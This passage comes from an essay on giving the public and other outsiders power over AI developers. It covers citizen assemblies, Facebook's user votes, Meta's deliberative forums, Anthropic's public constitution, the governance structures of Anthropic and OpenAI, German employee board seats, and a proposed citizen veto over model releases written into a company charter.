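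The European Commission's assembly was larger but dealt with AI as one topic among many. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states delivered 23 recommendations on democracy after three months. The Commission said only that these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Brussels also planned an assembly of about 65 residents for autumn 2026 to advise the regional government on responsible digital technology, as Hannaert (2026) describes in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*.

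None of these assemblies could bind an AI developer. Snohomish's recommendations might affect what the county buys, and the proposed Swiss tax would cost AI companies money, but only if elected politicians adopted them. More may follow. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended an assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, 99 officials, academics, business people and members of the public proposed a permanent assembly after a day of discussion in Edinburgh.

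The Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign for public deliberation within international AI governance, is modelled on a climate track that began at the COP30 summit in 2025. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies summarises the campaign's 2026 white paper, which asks international bodies to create "docking points" where they would hear and consider the conclusions of assemblies around the world. In September 2026 the campaign was still running workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Its proposals would let citizens address the people who write the rules, but would not give them direct power over the companies that have to follow those rules.

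### Consent assemblies on data

*From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes a proposal about data that comes closer to binding developers. It starts from the failure of consent notices, which most people click through without reading. Individual consent works even worse for AI training, because companies often reuse data collected years earlier for another purpose, and one person's messages or photographs can reveal a lot about others.

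Kyi and colleagues suggest asking a randomly selected panel of the people affected. The panel would hear from the company and other interested groups, discuss the plan, and then give consent, refuse it or attach conditions. If the law required a developer to obtain this consent, the panel would have a veto over an important ingredient of a training run. No such panel has met, and the researchers present the idea as speculative design, a way of imagining a future institution to work out what it would need.

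In one experiment, people negotiating over privacy settings agreed in 97.5% of cases, taking just over three minutes on average. The result is encouraging, but settling a few privacy preferences is much easier than deciding whether a company may train a model on millions of people's conversations.

The harder problem is that a majority would be consenting for everyone else. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and a person who never heard of the panel has not consented in that sense. Legislators could let individuals opt out after a panel approves, but then the company would again have to find and remove each person's data. They could instead use the panel only as an extra safeguard, with the power to stop the company but not to take away anyone's existing rights.

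## What happened when technology companies consulted the public

Technology companies have also consulted the public about their products and policies, but they have nearly always kept the right to ignore the results. Facebook came closest to giving up that right in 2009, when it promised to follow its users' votes if enough of them took part.

### Facebook's three votes

Early in 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. It backed down after an outcry. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could comment and vote on the service's governing documents, and that a vote would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Facebook excluded product launches and their timing from the process, so users could not have voted to hold a product back.

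*A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes how the system worked. Facebook drafted each change and published it for comment. If a draft drew 7,000 comments, users had a week to vote on it. Otherwise the change took effect. Facebook published twelve drafts between 2009 and 2012 and put three of them to a vote, the first without waiting for comments.

| Vote | Main question | Votes cast | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
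|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | New terms and the voting system itself | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 74% in favour | Adopted the draft |
| June 2012 | Revised terms and data policy | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted the draft |
| December 2012 | Ending the votes, with other changes | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted the draft |

Users supported Facebook's draft in the first vote. Facebook accepted the result even though turnout was about a hundredth of what the rule required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In 2012 users rejected the company's drafts twice. Both times Facebook applied the turnout rule it had waived in the first vote and adopted the drafts because too few people had voted.

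The threshold also became harder to reach as the site grew. A binding result required votes from 30% of users, which was about 60 million people in 2009 and about 300 million by December 2012. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reported that Facebook intended to lower the requirement, but it was still 30% when Facebook (2012) announced the June vote. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reported the final December count as 589,141 votes to keep the existing rules and 79,731 to change them. Turnout would have had to be about 450 times higher for the result to be binding.

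Many users did not know there was a vote. Engelmann and his co-authors analysed 5,269 comments posted around the time of the last vote and found frequent complaints about poor notice. One user found the notification in a spam folder the day after voting closed. Better publicity would have raised turnout, but probably not close to 30%, since few people want to read a data policy.

Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, gave Facebook's reasons for ending the votes. He argued that the system rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality because a set number of comments triggered a vote. He also cited Facebook's new status as a public company that answered to regulators around the world. Facebook offered webcasts and a way to send questions to its chief privacy officer in place of the votes. The objection to counting comments was reasonable, but Facebook could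 have addressed it by changing the trigger and keeping the vote. The privacy group EPIC urged the company to withdraw the plan, partly because it might break Facebook's earlier commitments to users.

Facebook could have avoided the turnout problem by putting the question to 1,000 randomly chosen users. If most of them had replied, the result would usually have been within about three percentage points of the view of all users. Far more people, 668,872, took part in the actual vote, but they had selected themselves, so the 88% majority does not show what the other billion users wanted.

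### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began consulting random samples of people through community forums in 2022. Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) called the forums "a new method for making decisions". They are deliberative polls, which survey people before and after discussion. Meta runs them online with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and software moderates the discussions in groups of eight to ten.

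After a trial on climate misinformation with 257 people, Meta held a forum in December 2022 on bullying in virtual reality. By its own count, 6,488 people from 32 countries took part. Meta asked them how far a platform's owner is responsible for protecting people from harassment in closed virtual spaces. The company says the forum directly influenced its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool that detects speech automatically, to people who build public spaces on its Horizon platform. This was a modest change to the product, and Meta is the only source for its connection to the forum.

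The first forum on generative AI followed in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed what principles should guide how chatbots deal with people. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that most participants would let a chatbot use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as people were told. Most also accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as people were told. Opinions on some questions moved by as much as 20.5% during the forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who had never used ChatGPT were generally more cautious than those who had, and that the two groups' views became more similar as they talked.

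Meta says in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the results influenced what its chatbots remember, how they notify users about their data, and its choice of a more neutral default style. It also reports an "overwhelming consensus" for letting chatbots use past conversations, whereas Broxmeyer had written only of a majority. A chatbot that remembers its users is also good for business. The forum may have persuaded Meta to add notices and controls it would otherwise have left out, but the company's account doesn't show that the public stopped it from doing anything it wanted to do.

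A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, brought together 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported personalised AI agents and preferred agents adapted to their own culture. Meta names no product that it changed as a result. It also leaves out chatbots as romantic partners and worries that they will replace human relationships, which were covered in press articles listed in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*. Stanford publishes the full results, which makes such omissions easier to spot.

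In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the Canadian AI developer Cohere in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were comfortable with agents doing routine work but wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters without safeguards such as asking for approval before completing an action. Academics and outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. This check helps prevent a company from steering the result, and a shared oversight body could copy it.

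The forums have become much smaller since 2022. If Stanford divided the 503 people evenly between India and the United States, the typical sampling error in each country would still be only about three percentage points. The narrower range of countries is a bigger loss, because a forum held in those two cannot show what people in Brazil or Nigeria think.

Meta chooses the subjects of its own forums. It looks for questions that are significant, difficult and broad, meaning that the answer should affect a whole category of policy rather than a single product. The breadth requirement makes sense for a panel that meets once, but it excludes the question of whether to release a particular model. Meta also promises to publish updates on what each forum has changed. This resembles a duty to respond, but it has no deadline and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

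### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic tested whether the public could write the rules used to train a model. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public influence over technology. The experiment used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. The model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles. It then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and Anthropic uses those choices to train it further. Changing the principles therefore changes the model without anyone rating thousands of answers by hand.

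The two organisations recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, sex, income and region. They asked them to help "pick rules for our AI Chatbot", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online tool where they could vote on statements written by others or add their own, but could not reply to each other. Polis then groups people who vote alike, so organisers can see which statements have support across the groups.

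Staff removed duplicates, selected the statements with broad support and reworded them as instructions that the training method could use. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution were also in Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's preferences differed from the company's in some areas. For example, the public put more weight on balanced information and on being helpful to people with disabilities.

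"Collective Constitutional AI" (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to recast the question positively where the other model would refuse to answer.

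These results show that a company can train a model on principles written by the public without making the model less capable. They are weaker evidence that the public writes better rules than experts do. The comparison involved only one public constitution, and another 1,000 people might have written a different one. Anthropic's staff could also have written the same principles, and the model would have been just as unbiased. The best reason to involve the public is one a bias test cannot measure, which is that people have a claim to influence rules they will live under.

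Anthropic chose the question it put to the public and was free to ignore the answer. It built the model trained on the public's principles for research and did not replace its commercial model with it. But Anthropic later used one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to help train a Claude model that it released.

Anthropic has not repeated the experiment for its main constitution. In January 2026 it published a new one, which a small internal team wrote with contributions from the model and a few outside experts, according to Landemore. She notes that the tens of millions of people who use Claude had no part in writing it. Anthropic could have asked a citizen panel to review the experts' draft, which would have avoided two problems with having the public write the document. A crowd may well write a less coherent document than experts can, and Anthropic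 might reasonably worry about training a powerful model on a list of popular statements.

In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. That was about 80 times as many people as in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, but they gave the company less direction. The 2023 participants voted on rules, while Landemore mentions no vote in describing the interviews. Interviewing only Claude users also left out people who avoid AI because of its risks.

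### OpenAI's grants and later survey

In its first attempt, OpenAI paid other people to design ways of consulting the public. Its Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants in 2023. Their prototypes included deliberative polls and a scheme for communities to look for harmful behaviour in models. OpenAI defined the task and did not promise to use any of the methods or to follow the opinions they gathered. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI could do with as many users as it has.

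OpenAI set up a small Collective Alignment team in 2024 to build on the prototypes. In August 2025 the company published a survey in which about 1,000 people from several countries judged how its models should answer contentious requests. It compared their preferences with the Model Spec, its values document. OpenAI reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The survey had a more direct effect than the grants because it influenced the rules for models already in use. But OpenAI wrote the document, chose the requests and decided which disagreements to act on.

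### How much authority the companies gave away

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-level scale for comparing such exercises, modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale measures how much power over a decision has passed from a company or government to a democratic process.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Company cases that Ovadya and colleagues place there |
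|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the company decides alone | – |
| L1 | Informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes | Meta's Community Forums; arguably Anthropic's public constitution |
| L2 | Produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | – |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | – |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and makes a binding decision | Meta's Oversight Board, for rulings on individual posts |
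| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | – |

Two members of the team worked at Meta, but there is little sign that they favoured the company, since its forums are at the lowest level at which the public has any influence. Under the same definitions, OpenAI's survey would be at L1. Claude's January 2026 constitution belongs at L0, because Anthropic consulted experts but had no process in which members of the public took part as equals.

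The Oversight Board is a panel that Meta created in 2020 to review its decisions about what people may post. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its broader policy advice does not. Ovadya and colleagues point out that the board was not designed to represent the public. Meta gave its representative forums only an advisory role.

Facebook's votes are harder to grade. Their rules were close to L4, because 7,000 comments started a vote automatically and a large enough turnout made the result binding. But the turnout rule was impossible to meet in practice, so the votes worked like L1. A company could make the same kind of promise to a citizen panel, for instance by agreeing to obey any decision that 95% of members support. A scheme's grade should therefore depend on how often its conditions are likely to be met.

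The level also doesn't measure how important the decision is. The Oversight Board's L4 power over one post matters less than an L2 power over the release of a frontier model would. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has serious effects on outsiders who cannot easily avoid them. One of their examples is the choice of safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. The companies' exercises dealt with chatbot manners, memory, harassment and terms of service. In these exercises, no company asked the public how much risk of mass harm would be acceptable or whether a training run should go ahead.

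A higher level is not always better, because a binding process can commit the company to a poor decision if the participants are badly informed or unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also propose judging the quality of the process, the company's ability to carry out the result and the public's trust in it. Anthropic's experiment would have been risky at L3, since people voted on short statements without a briefing or discussion.

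### The charge of public relations

In 2009, researchers called Facebook's first vote "democracy theatre", meant to ward off criticism rather than hand over control. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own method of public deliberation, makes a similar charge against OpenAI in an essay. It describes the Democratic Inputs grants as closer to market research and unconnected to the company's decisions about releasing models. It also argues that OpenAI should have asked how to develop AI democratically instead of how AI could improve democracy.

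The essay is less convincing about the quality of the public's suggestions to Anthropic. It quotes statements such as "AI should be more convenient" as proof that participants had too little context. That statement is too vague to train a model on, but another of the essay's examples, that an AI should say when it doesn't know something, is a sensible rule that developers have struggled to get models to follow. It is impressive that participants produced usable rules without a briefing. The essay is more convincing when it says that a constitution influences only part of a model's training and leaves the rest of its development to the company.

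A consultation can be good publicity and still change a company's behaviour. The clearest test is what the company does when the public opposes its plans. Facebook went ahead despite public opposition twice in 2012. Meta's forums have hardly been tested in this way, because the published results mostly favour features that the company wanted, with conditions attached. OpenAI changed some of its rules after people disagreed with them, but the company chose which ones to change. This doesn't prove that executives were insincere, but it shows that the public had only their sincerity to rely on.

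The usual reply is that these were trials, and that they produced methods other bodies can use. The Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy that ran several of the forums for Meta, concludes that they are feasible, allow informed discussion and lead to recommendations that a company can act on. The consultancy is not a neutral judge, but the record supports its claim that the forums are feasible. Before 2022 it was not obvious that anyone could get more than 6,000 people in 32 countries to deliberate on one question. Anthropic's experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles the public has written. In her plan for a worldwide consultation, Landemore relies on both results when she appeals to the companies to go further.

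Ovadya and colleagues add that companies need practice, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. But if the early trials were steps towards sharing power, later ones should have reached higher levels. Meta was at L1 in 2022 and remained there in 2025, after five forums. Anthropic tried a public constitution in 2023 and wrote its next one without public input. The methods have improved, with better software and independent checks on the briefings, but the companies have kept the same control over the result.

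Consultations may also do some harm if they persuade legislators that companies are already dealing with the problem. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom the Odyssean Institute quotes, thinks more public participation in AI is expensive and the wrong remedy. He wants to make the government's existing administrative bodies more democratic instead. That would be a better use of effort where a regulator has power over the decision, but no regulator decided whether OpenAI should release GPT-6.1 Astra.

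Moving up one level would not be difficult. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's experiment could have counted as L2 if the company had decided in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it would accept or reject them. For example, it could have announced that every principle with 80% support would go into Claude's constitution unless a named group of safety staff found it dangerous and published the reason. Anthropic would have kept a veto, but everyone could have seen when it was used. The promise would still have depended on the company's goodwill unless a contract or law made it enforceable.

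## Trusts, employee directors and lottery seats on company boards

A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, is harder to change than an internal policy, which executives can rewrite at will. Courts enforce the charter, and amending it normally requires the consent of both directors and shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI have each used their legal structure to give a separate body power over who sits on the board. Each body's members choose their own successors.

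### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors may weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* think this gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

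The company therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust kept a special share that elects four of the seven directors, The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a second special share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

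A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the trustees also decide by majority, three trustees and four founders can choose the entire board, whatever the public shareholders want.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to Anthropic, for example, the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, in 2026. Choosing their own successors makes the trustees more independent than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whom the company's leaders appoint. But even with short terms, only people the existing trustees want can join, and the public has no part in the choice.

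The trust has no veto over a model's release. Under the prospectus, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to persuade its directors to act, or replace them. Anthropic must at least warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

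Even the trust's majority on the board has been fragile. The trust gained it only in April 2026, when it appointed its fourth director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. Another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the company's chief executive broke ties, so the trust's delay in filling the seat gave the deciding vote to the person it was supposed to restrain.

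### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The charter in force before the listing did not include this override, so loops presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Under the new arrangement that came with the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

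Employees vote on this through a special class of shares, and the number each employee holds depends almost entirely on how much ordinary stock they have pledged to charity. An early engineer who has pledged 10,000 shares will have roughly ten times the votes of a colleague who has pledged 1,000. Voting power is therefore very unequal, and the votes cover only a few matters.

There is a reasonable case for some override, because trustees who answer to nobody could misuse their power. Requiring both founders and employees to agree is safer than trusting either group alone. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, so the people under supervision hold one of the two approvals needed to remove their supervisor, and the other must come from employees who work for them.

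The special shares of founders and employees will eventually lapse. This happens after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row. The board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms would slow down a hostile investor trying to replace the directors, but also anyone with a good reason to replace them.

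Because the trust controls Anthropic's board, the company is exempt from Nasdaq's usual rule that only independent directors may be in charge of nominating new ones. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust still elects its own four directors, so her place on the committee mainly affects nominations for the other three seats.

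### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its business is now also a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The foundation's directors choose their own successors. When the arrangement began, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. This overlap makes the foundation a weak check on the company, though Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's board.

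On paper, the foundation has one power that Anthropic's trust lacks. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California let Kolter's committee require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. State officials also receive notice of major changes to the structure, so OpenAI cannot dismantle it without their knowledge.

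| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | The existing trustees | The foundation's existing directors |
| Company directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| Power over a single release | None, except through its directors | Its safety committee can halt the release |
| Main weakness | Founders and employees together can overrule it | Most of its members began as directors of the company too |

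A citizen panel could replace either body without much change to the legal structure. The special share used to elect Anthropic's directors carries no right to profits, and a panel drawn by lot could instruct its holder as easily as five trustees can.

### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. They had the legal right to do so. OpenAI's structure at the time gave its directors no duty to increase profits, and investors could not vote them out.

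Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that many of them held valuable shares in the company. Venture capitalists joined the campaign. Altman got his job back five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

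The directors reversed their decision to replace Altman because almost all the staff would otherwise have left, not because a court or shareholder vote overturned it. Their authority depended on the staff's willingness to work for his replacement, which no charter can compel.

A veto over a release requires less cooperation, because the company only has to hold the model back, and a judge can order it to do so. But staff who expected to make money from the launch could still threaten to leave, and a rival eager to hire them would make the threat credible. Panel members could probably resist this pressure better than OpenAI's directors did, since they would have no duty to keep the business running. For the same reason, they might give too little weight to real damage from a delay.

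Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors that weekend that the same thing could not happen at his company. That assurance is hard to accept in full, because directors elected by the trust could vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and his staff could threaten to leave with him. The employees' special shares would now also give them a formal way to support him.

Investors can also pressure a company without voting. Google and Amazon each hold non-voting shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. If either company disliked a panel's decision, Anthropic's executives would have to take its objections seriously.

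### A pledge that Anthropic could withdraw

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for their dangers. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. This may be right, and the same fear makes cooperation so fragile in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt. But the original promise mattered most when stopping would let a rival get ahead, and the rewrite exempts that situation. A company gives up much less if it pauses only when it is comfortably ahead.

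Anthropic followed its own procedure, which did not require consent from anyone outside the company. Executives proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, which had not yet filled all its seats. If a citizens' assembly had held a veto over the pause rule, Anthropic would have had to convince people with no shares in the company that continuing to race was safer for them. It might have succeeded, and the public would then have had a reason to trust the new rule.

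On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may be sincere, but the company could revise a pledge made in a speech even more easily than a policy. The prospectus is more guarded, and thezvi reads it as committing the company to admit outside evaluators but not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

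Anthropic has also changed the purpose stated in its charter. The 2021 version dedicated the company to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", but every later version up to 2024 refers instead to humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The new wording gives directors more room to argue that a present harm is worth accepting for the sake of the distant future, though the change is probably harmless.

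### Staff without a vote

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published by employees of AI companies in July 2026, calls for Washington to support a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees have signed it. They know more about the risks than almost anyone outside the companies, and by speaking together they made it harder for an employer to single one of them out.

They appealed to the government because they had no vote inside their companies. Amodei's essay two months later made much the same appeal in nearly the same words, so the letter may have influenced him or made it easier for him to say what he already believed. No developer had to act on it. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff got their way within days by threatening to leave. Workers with scarce skills can clearly force a company to change course, but they did it then to bring back a chief executive and protect shares that a collapse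 would have made worthless. Whether they would take the same risk to stop a profitable release is unknown.

### What German employee directors have changed

Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the managers and can dismiss them. By law, employees elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 workers and half in those with more than 2,000. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, so if it were a German company with all its staff in Germany, they would elect six of the twelve supervisory board members.

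Employee directors would still lose if they all voted one way and the shareholders' directors all voted the other, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who casts a second vote if the board ties twice. To win, they need the vote of at least one director from the other side. They do get to see the company's plans and question its managers, which staff cannot do by writing a letter.

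Economists long feared that employee board seats would deter investors, who would expect workers to take the profits of any new factory as higher wages. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring new stock corporations with fewer than 500 workers to reserve a third of their board seats for employees, but older ones had to keep those seats. Firms founded just before and just after the change were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the seats.

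The firms with employee directors invested more and outsourced less of their work. They did not pay higher wages than comparable firms, and there was no clear effect on profits. One explanation is that regular contact on the board made each side more willing to trust the other's promises.

Equal representation may cost owners more. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) estimated that German companies whose employees held half the board seats traded at 31% less than companies where they held a third. But German law gives employees half the seats at companies with more than 2,000 workers, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of the seats from the effect of company size. Similarly, Norwegian firms with employee directors seemed to pay better, but the difference disappeared when researchers accounted for firm size and union membership.

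For an AI developer, the German evidence weakens the objection that any seat for non-owners will ruin the company, but it gives much less reason to expect employee directors to protect the public. Employee directors held ten of the twenty seats on Volkswagen's board while the company sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. They may not have known about the cheating, but employees had elected them to look after jobs and wages, and the people who breathed the fumes had no vote in choosing directors.

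### Directors drawn by lot

In *Learning from Ancient Athens*, Osterloh, Zeitoun and Frey propose protecting employees, suppliers, customers and local communities with seats on the company's board, filled by lot. They justify this on business grounds, arguing that all these groups invest in a company, for instance by learning skills that are useless elsewhere, and will invest more if the company cannot easily exploit them afterwards.

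In *Governance*, Hossam Zeitoun explained to Swann a plan for a company board with two chambers. Shareholders would elect one chamber, as they elect boards now, and a lottery among the company's stakeholders would fill the other. The two chambers would have to agree on decisions.

Zeitoun thinks Germany's model works reasonably well but leaves out everyone except shareholders and employees. Adding an elected director for every other group would make a board slow and quarrelsome, because each would defend their own group's interests. A chatbot's customers would also have trouble electing anyone sensible, because tens of millions of people would be choosing among strangers. Hardly any of them would vote, as happened in Facebook's votes, so an organised minority could easily win. If the company appointed the representatives instead, it would choose agreeable ones. A third option is an independent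 board that balances everyone's interests as it sees fit, but Zeitoun objects that nobody can know beforehand whether it will be benevolent. Anthropic's trust is quite close to this model.

A lottery avoids campaigning and patronage, but someone still has to define the pool. Suppose a developer has 5,300 employees and 50 million users and draws 20 people from all of them with equal chances. An employee would get a seat in about one of every 470 such draws. To ensure that both groups were represented, the company would have to reserve seats for each, and the split would largely decide how the chamber voted. People outside both groups can also be harmed, such as a hospital patient whose records an AI agent steals, so the company would need to reserve seats for the general public as well.

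Zeitoun relies on volunteers and expects a larger number of them to make the chamber more representative, but that is true only if people of all kinds become more willing to serve. If the company's keenest customers volunteer at ten times the rate of everyone else, inviting twice as many people will double both groups and leave their proportions unchanged. His warning about the list from which names are drawn is better supported, because jury researchers trace most bias to faulty lists rather than to the draw. He would also let people challenge a selected member, as lawyers can challenge jurors in American courts, with a neutral person deciding each challenge.

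The chamber would acquire power gradually, starting with only the right to make suggestions that the shareholders' chamber had to discuss. If that worked, the new chamber would get a veto or an equal vote on a fixed list of subjects. Managers could take the first steps without amending the charter. Zeitoun expects them to lead because a small shareholder who campaigned for the change would bear the cost while all the others shared the benefit.

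Gradual steps would give everyone practice, but Meta's forums also began as advisory and were still advisory three years later. Managers who start a scheme voluntarily can also stop before it constrains them. A developer could make the plan more credible by setting the dates of the later stages in its charter at the outset, so that executives would need an amendment to stop the chamber from gaining its veto. No large listed company appears to have tried the two-chamber board.

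### A release veto in the charter

Giving a panel of citizens a veto over some model releases would be a smaller change than adding a second chamber. Suppose a developer's charter requires an outside body to select 60 people each year by stratified lottery from the electoral roll and train them. Whenever the company wants to release a model above a published level of capability, the body draws 15 of the 60 to judge whether the model meets the company's release standard. The company can release the model only if at least ten of them agree that it does.

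The second draw, which picks each panel of 15 from the pool of 60, makes capture harder. Athens assigned jurors on the day of the trial for the same reason. If the company won over six members of a fixed panel, it would need only four more votes to reach the required ten. If it won over six members of the pool, it could expect only one or two of them to sit on any given panel.

Directors' duties are the first legal difficulty. Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the law or the charter provides otherwise, so directors who simply promised to obey a panel could be accused of giving up their own judgement. Writing the panel's veto into the charter largely solves this problem. But people who exercise a board's powers under a charter also take on a board's duties, so a shareholder might sue a panel member for blocking a model. The charter can protect panel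 members from damages for honest mistakes, as charters commonly do for directors, and the company can promise to cover their legal costs. Neither protection should apply to a member who takes a bribe.

Confidentiality is harder to maintain after a company lists its shares. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading, so news that moved its shares by 1% would change its value by about $20 billion. The panel's fifteen members would know before the market did if a major model had failed. They would need to sign confidentiality agreements and stop trading shares in the company and its rivals, and they would face the criminal penalties that already apply to insiders. Some test results could help an attacker, so the panel might have to read those in a secure room. An inspector who works for the panel should decide what to black out, because the company could use that power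 to hide the worst findings. Members also need a right to take evidence of wrongdoing to the authorities.

The veto also needs protection from directors and shareholders who want to remove it. A Delaware board can normally propose a charter amendment and pass it with a majority of shareholders' votes. At Anthropic, four directors and four founders might be enough. A charter can set a higher threshold, but determined owners might still reach it if the panel blocked their company's plans. Requiring the panel's consent for any change to the veto would be safer. Because shareholders vote on amendments, the company could issue a special share with no right to profits, like the one Anthropic's trust holds, and give it to a trustee who must vote as the panel directs. The trustee could also go to court if the company ignored a veto, whereas 15 citizens without shares might have no standing to sue.

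The share would need to include a right to block other ways of avoiding the panel. Otherwise, the company could merge with another firm, sell the model to a subsidiary that has no panel, or call a new model an update. The charter should therefore define a release by what the model can do and who can use it, and should treat any transfer of the model to someone else as a release.

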